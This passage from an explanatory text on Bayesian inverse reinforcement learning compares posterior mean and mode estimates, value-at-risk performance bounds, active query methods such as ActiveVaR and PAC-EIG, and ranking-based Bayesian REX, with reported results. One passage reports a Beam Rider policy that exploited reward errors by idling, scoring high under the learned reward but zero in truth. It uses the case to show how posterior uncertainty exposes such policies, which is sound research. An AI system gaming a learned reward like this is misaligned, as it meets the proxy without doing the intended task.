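This happens because few rewards fit the demonstrations. Solving the value equations shows that moving right from the left end is optimal only if the left end's reward is at most about 26% of the right end's. Only about 13% of possible reward pairs meet this condition. Choi and Kim say their Gaussian prior has its mean at the true reward, but this is true only before they limit the rewards to between 0 and 1. The limits shift the prior means to about 0.47 and 0.54, and the demonstrations were too weak to move them far enough.

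The example is consistent with the theorem because Choi and Kim judge the policy by one true reward, whereas the theorem concerns the average loss over all the rewards that remain possible. Disagreeing with the demonstrator can also be sensible. Suppose one of routes A and B is worth 1 and the other 0, with equal probability either way, and route C is worth 0.8 in both cases. C has the highest mean reward. It loses 0.2 in both cases, while A and B each lose 0.5 on average. But an ideal demonstrator would never choose C, so an observer who wants to identify the ideal demonstrator's policy should not choose it either.

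Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on the grids described earlier. The table gives the policy loss.

| Grid and number of weights | Mean, uniform prior | Mode, uniform prior | Mean, Gaussian prior | Mode, Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 weights | 1.38 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24, 144 weights | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32 × 32, 64 weights | 0.35 | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
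| 32 × 32, 256 weights | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The mode did better in seven of the eight comparisons, although with the uniform prior its reward estimates were less accurate in all four problems. If the prior and the behavioural model are correct, the exact posterior mean cannot do worse on average. The Gaussian prior was correct, so the prior doesn't explain the mean's higher losses there. The sampler may not have converged, the Boltzmann model did not match the optimal demonstrator, and each figure averages only ten sets of demonstrations. These results are good evidence that the mode is easier to compute well, but they don't show that it is the better target.

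A simulated car race gave a similar result. The demonstrator, who wanted to reach a goal and slightly preferred high speed, needed 20.4 steps on average. The policy for the mode took 24.8 steps and the policy for the mean took 33.0. Both estimates made the preference for speed about three times too strong. It was slightly stronger in the mean, which was enough to keep the car racing around the track for longer.

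### Which loss each choice serves

| What the observer wants to minimise | What to choose |
|---|---|
| Expected policy loss | The optimal policy for the mean reward |
| Expected squared error of the reward | The mean reward |
| Expected absolute error of the reward | The median reward for each state |
| The chance of picking the wrong reward from a finite list | The most probable reward |
| The expected number of states with a wrong action | In each state, the action most likely to be optimal |

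The last row comes closest to identifying the ideal demonstrator's policy. None of these choices gives special weight to disasters, so a cautious observer can instead maximise the conditional value at risk, which is the average return in the worst cases under the posterior, such as the worst 10%.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares this cautious choice with planning for the mean on the same 100 random grids as before, where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 100. With samples from ValueWalk, caution raised the average in the worst tenth of cases from 59.9 to 62.1 and reduced the expected return under the posterior from 112.1 to 107.7. The score under the true reward hardly changed. With AVRIL's much less accurate posterior, caution raised the true score from −22.2 to 36.7. The policy that was optimal under the true reward averaged −4.1 in the worst tenth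 of cases, because it was not chosen to avoid states whose rewards the demonstrations had left uncertain.

### Bounding the loss of a policy

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use posterior samples to estimate how bad a policy might be by bounding its value at risk. The 95% value at risk is the smallest number that the policy loss stays at or below with at least 95% posterior probability.

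For the courier with α = 2, the posterior probability was 84% that A is better by 1 and 16% that the routes are equal. Copying the courier means taking B on 20% of days. This loses 0.2 if A is better and nothing if the routes are equal, so the policy's 95% value at risk is 0.2. The value at risk is 0 for always taking A and 1 for always taking B.

In larger problems, Brown and Niekum describe the reward as a weighted sum of known features and proceed as follows:

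1. Scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1. Otherwise, multiplying the reward by a constant could make the loss as large as one likes.
2. Draw N rewards from the posterior with a version of PolicyWalk that keeps to this scale.
3. For each sampled reward, calculate the loss of the policy.
4. Sort the losses from smallest to largest and report number k, where k = Nq + z√(Nq(1 − q)) − ½, rounded up.

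Here q is the chosen quantile, such as 0.95, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 1,000 samples, k is 961 instead of 950. The extra 11 places allow for the chance that the samples contain too few large losses. The formula assumes independent samples, but successive steps of PolicyWalk are strongly correlated, so a short run needs a larger margin.

Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random 9 × 9 grids, using policies from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The table compares the results with an older bound that does not use the posterior.

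| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | How often the true loss was lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% value at risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% value at risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Older bound | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the 0.94 that the new method achieved with one. It is useless for small records, since no policy could lose more than 10 on these grids. (The best and worst squares differ in reward by at most 1, and with γ = 0.9 such a difference adds up to at most 10.)

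The bound can also rank policies. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum provided one demonstration of careful driving with random lane changes. The bound was 0.85 for a policy that drove safely but preferred the right lane, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars, and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A worst-case comparison of features put the safe policy last, because its use of the lanes differed most from the demonstrator's.

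These results assume that the behavioural model, features and dynamics are correct, and that a uniform prior is reasonable. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, the bounds were reliable for α above 1 and up to 10. With α = 50, they were often below the true loss because the method treated the random actions as deliberate. The bounds also do not account for hypotheses that the model excludes, such as the reversed courier.

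### Asking about the right states

If the bound is too high, the observer can ask for more demonstrations. In 2009, Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed the first method for choosing these queries. The observer asks which action the demonstrator would take in the state where the posterior leaves the most uncertainty about the demonstrator's action probabilities. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can waste queries.

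In their example, α is 2. At one junction, the first action earns 5 or 7 with equal probability and the second earns 1. At another junction, each action independently earns 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise. Lopes and colleagues' method queries the first junction, where the uncertainty is 1 bit, compared with 0.86 bits at the second. But the best action at the first junction is already known. The demonstrator takes it either 99.97% or 99.9994% of the time, and one more answer would reveal almost nothing about which.

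A 2023 method queries the demonstrator in the state where its next action is hardest to predict. This criterion doesn't separate the demonstrator's randomness from the observer's ignorance. Bajgar and colleagues tested the method on a grid containing a jail, where every action had the same effect. A Boltzmann demonstrator acts at random there, so the method queried the jail every time and gained no useful information.

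Brown and colleagues choose queries by risk instead, in a method called ActiveVaR. It computes the optimal policy for the most probable reward and finds the starting state from which this policy has the highest value at risk. It then asks the demonstrator what to do there, updates the posterior and repeats until every state's value at risk is below a chosen threshold. To make the threshold easier to interpret, the observer can divide the loss by the optimal value, so that 5% means the policy comes within 5% of the best possible return. (This works only if the optimal value is positive.)

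ActiveVaR ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect the policy. In one grid, every path from the right-hand side crossed a blue square, so the agent had no choice about crossing one. After one query there, ActiveVaR next queried a state beside a yellow square, while Lopes and colleagues' method again queried a state beside a blue one. On another grid, random querying took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

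The demonstrator can also criticise a path the robot proposes, marking its good and bad parts. This is useful for someone who can recognise good behaviour but can't perform it. One method chooses paths by how much information it expects to gain from them. It learned more per query than ActiveVaR, but took 866 seconds to choose each query, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds.

ActiveVaR can still query the wrong state, because the risk at one state may come from a later choice. Suppose an agent first chooses between rewards of 2 and −2, then between 10 and −10, without knowing which action gives which reward. With γ = 0.9, two wrong choices reduce the return from the first state by 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22, while a wrong choice reduces the return from the second by 20, so ActiveVaR queries the first. A reliable answer there would reduce the expected loss, averaged over both starting states, from 10.5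 to 9.5, whereas one about the second state would reduce it to 1.

### A probabilistic guarantee

Bajgar and colleagues' method, PAC-EIG, looks for a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its loss is below ε with a posterior probability of at least 1 − δ. Each action in each state may be no better than the current policy's choice, better by less than ε(1 − γ), or better by at least that much. The method requests a demonstration from the starting state that is expected to give the most information about which of these categories the actions fall into.

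The guarantee has a simple logic. If no policy meets the standard yet, there must be a state where the current choice may be right but also has some chance of being seriously wrong. A Boltzmann demonstrator behaves differently in the two cases, so the answer provides information. With n states and k actions, the expected gain is at least

δ(1 − exp(−α(1 − γ)ε))² / (4k²(k − 1)³n)

The total uncertainty about the records is finite, so dividing it by this minimum gain limits the expected number of queries.

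However, the limit is far too high to help with planning. With 100 states, four actions, α = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion queries. The guarantee also assumes that the observer knows α. In experiments on 10 × 10 grids with two possible starting states, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the standard with ε = δ = 0.1 after only 50 queries, and its policy had no loss under the true reward. ActiveVaR did worse there, but roughly matched PAC-EIG on 8 × 8 grids where the agent could start anywhere.

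Bajgar and colleagues offer a second criterion, Reward-EIG, for observers who want the reward itself. It may keep selecting a state where the best action is already clear. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses it to test whether QVIRL's approximate posterior is good enough for choosing queries. On small grids with up to 30 queries, QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after 10. In a spacecraft-landing simulator, where ValueWalk would be too slow, QVIRL learned much faster with either Reward-EIG or ActiveVaR than with random queries.

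All these queries reduce the uncertainty that comes from a short record. They show how the demonstrator acts in states that the record covers poorly. If the Boltzmann model is correct, this is enough to find the ideal policy for the same environment. The queries can't distinguish between rewards that predict the same behaviour in that environment, such as the true and shaped rewards at the original fork.

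### Choosing the environment

Villin and colleagues address that ambiguity by choosing the dynamics in which the demonstrator acts. They look for the most informative dynamics by measuring how sensitive the optimal policy under each candidate is to small changes in the reward. They then pick the dynamics whose optimal policy is most sensitive to the changes the observer has learned least about.

After n queries, the error in transferring the policy to any available environment is roughly proportional to 1/n. In the experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. Error may remain in other environments if they depend on parts of the reward that no available environment reveals. The analysis uses soft Q-values with a known confidence parameter, and setting that parameter wrongly adds an error that more queries do not remove.

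### Ranking poor demonstrations

Choosing better demonstrations to request doesn't help much if the demonstrator can't do the task. Someone who always spills the coffee will spill it again when the robot asks for another attempt. But that person can still compare two failed attempts and say that spilling half a cup is better than spilling three quarters, which is evidence that spilling less is better.

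Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, build a posterior from such rankings. Their method, Bayesian REX, uses the Bradley–Terry model. If R(τ) is the total reward along a demonstration τ, the probability that someone ranks τ₂ above τ₁ is

exp(αR(τ₂)) / (exp(αR(τ₁)) + exp(αR(τ₂)))

This formula contains no Q-values, so the sampler never has to solve a planning problem. A trained neural network speeds it up further by summarising each video frame as 64 features, which are added up once for every demonstration. Each new proposal then takes only a few multiplications. A laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes, whereas standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours for a single sample.

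For each of five Atari games, the researchers gave Bayesian REX 12 poor demonstrations, with all 66 pairs correctly ranked. They then trained one policy on the posterior mean and another on the mode. The table shows the game scores.

| Game | Best demonstration | Policy for the mean | Policy for the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 |
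| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 |

Both policies beat the best demonstration in every game. The mean did much better than the mode in Enduro and was never far behind in the other games, which is the opposite of Choi and Kim's result. The rankings came from the true scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method copes with human ranking errors. On small grids, the same researchers found that ordinary Bayesian IRL was clearly better with more than five optimal demonstrations, while Bayesian REX was better with poor but ranked ones.

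The posterior also helped expose a policy that exploited errors in the reward. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing survived for a very long time and had the highest expected return under the posterior, 102.5, although its true score was zero. But its 5th-percentile return was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best ordinary policy.

A low 5th percentile indicates uncertainty, and the policy may still behave well. In Breakout, the policy optimised for the posterior mode had a true score of 401 but a 5th percentile of −370, because it did things that no demonstration had shown. A policy that never released the ball had a 5th percentile of 1.0. One run of each policy was then added to the rankings, with the good policy above all the demonstrations and the idle one below them. This raised the 5th percentile to 289 for the good policy and lowered it to −13.5 for the idle one.

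Rankings can therefore help identify which of a demonstrator's habits are mistakes, if that person judges better than they perform. Rankings of short clips can also distinguish some rewards that choices cannot. At the original fork, the shaped reward gave 4.5 for going right and a penalty at every later step. A person who compares only the first step of each route would prefer left under the true reward and right under the shaped one. These conclusions assume that people rank better outcomes higher, which more rankings by the same person cannot prove.

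### Asking about neglected features

A demonstrator may neglect part of a task because there is too much to attend to. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee and keeps it away from a laptop, but pays little attention to its distance from a person nearby. The posterior may then suggest that this distance doesn't matter. If the robot uses that posterior to choose its questions, it wastes the first few on correcting the error.

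Merker and colleagues first sort the features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected and those irrelevant to the task. They then replace the misleading posterior with a new prior that keeps what the demonstrations revealed about the well-taught features, is flat for the neglected ones and is concentrated near zero for the irrelevant ones. The robot shows the person two movements, chosen to be as informative as possible, and asks which is better. It also tells the person which features to focus on, and the likelihood depends only on those.

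In simulations, the new prior improved on standard preference learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, the prior and the explanations each improved the inferred reward significantly, and they worked better together. This approach reduces the risk of concluding that a user doesn't care about a feature they merely overlooked, but it depends on sorting the features correctly. If the robot wrongly classes a feature as irrelevant, the prior sets that feature's weight close to zero, and later answers can't correct this because the likelihood leaves the feature out.
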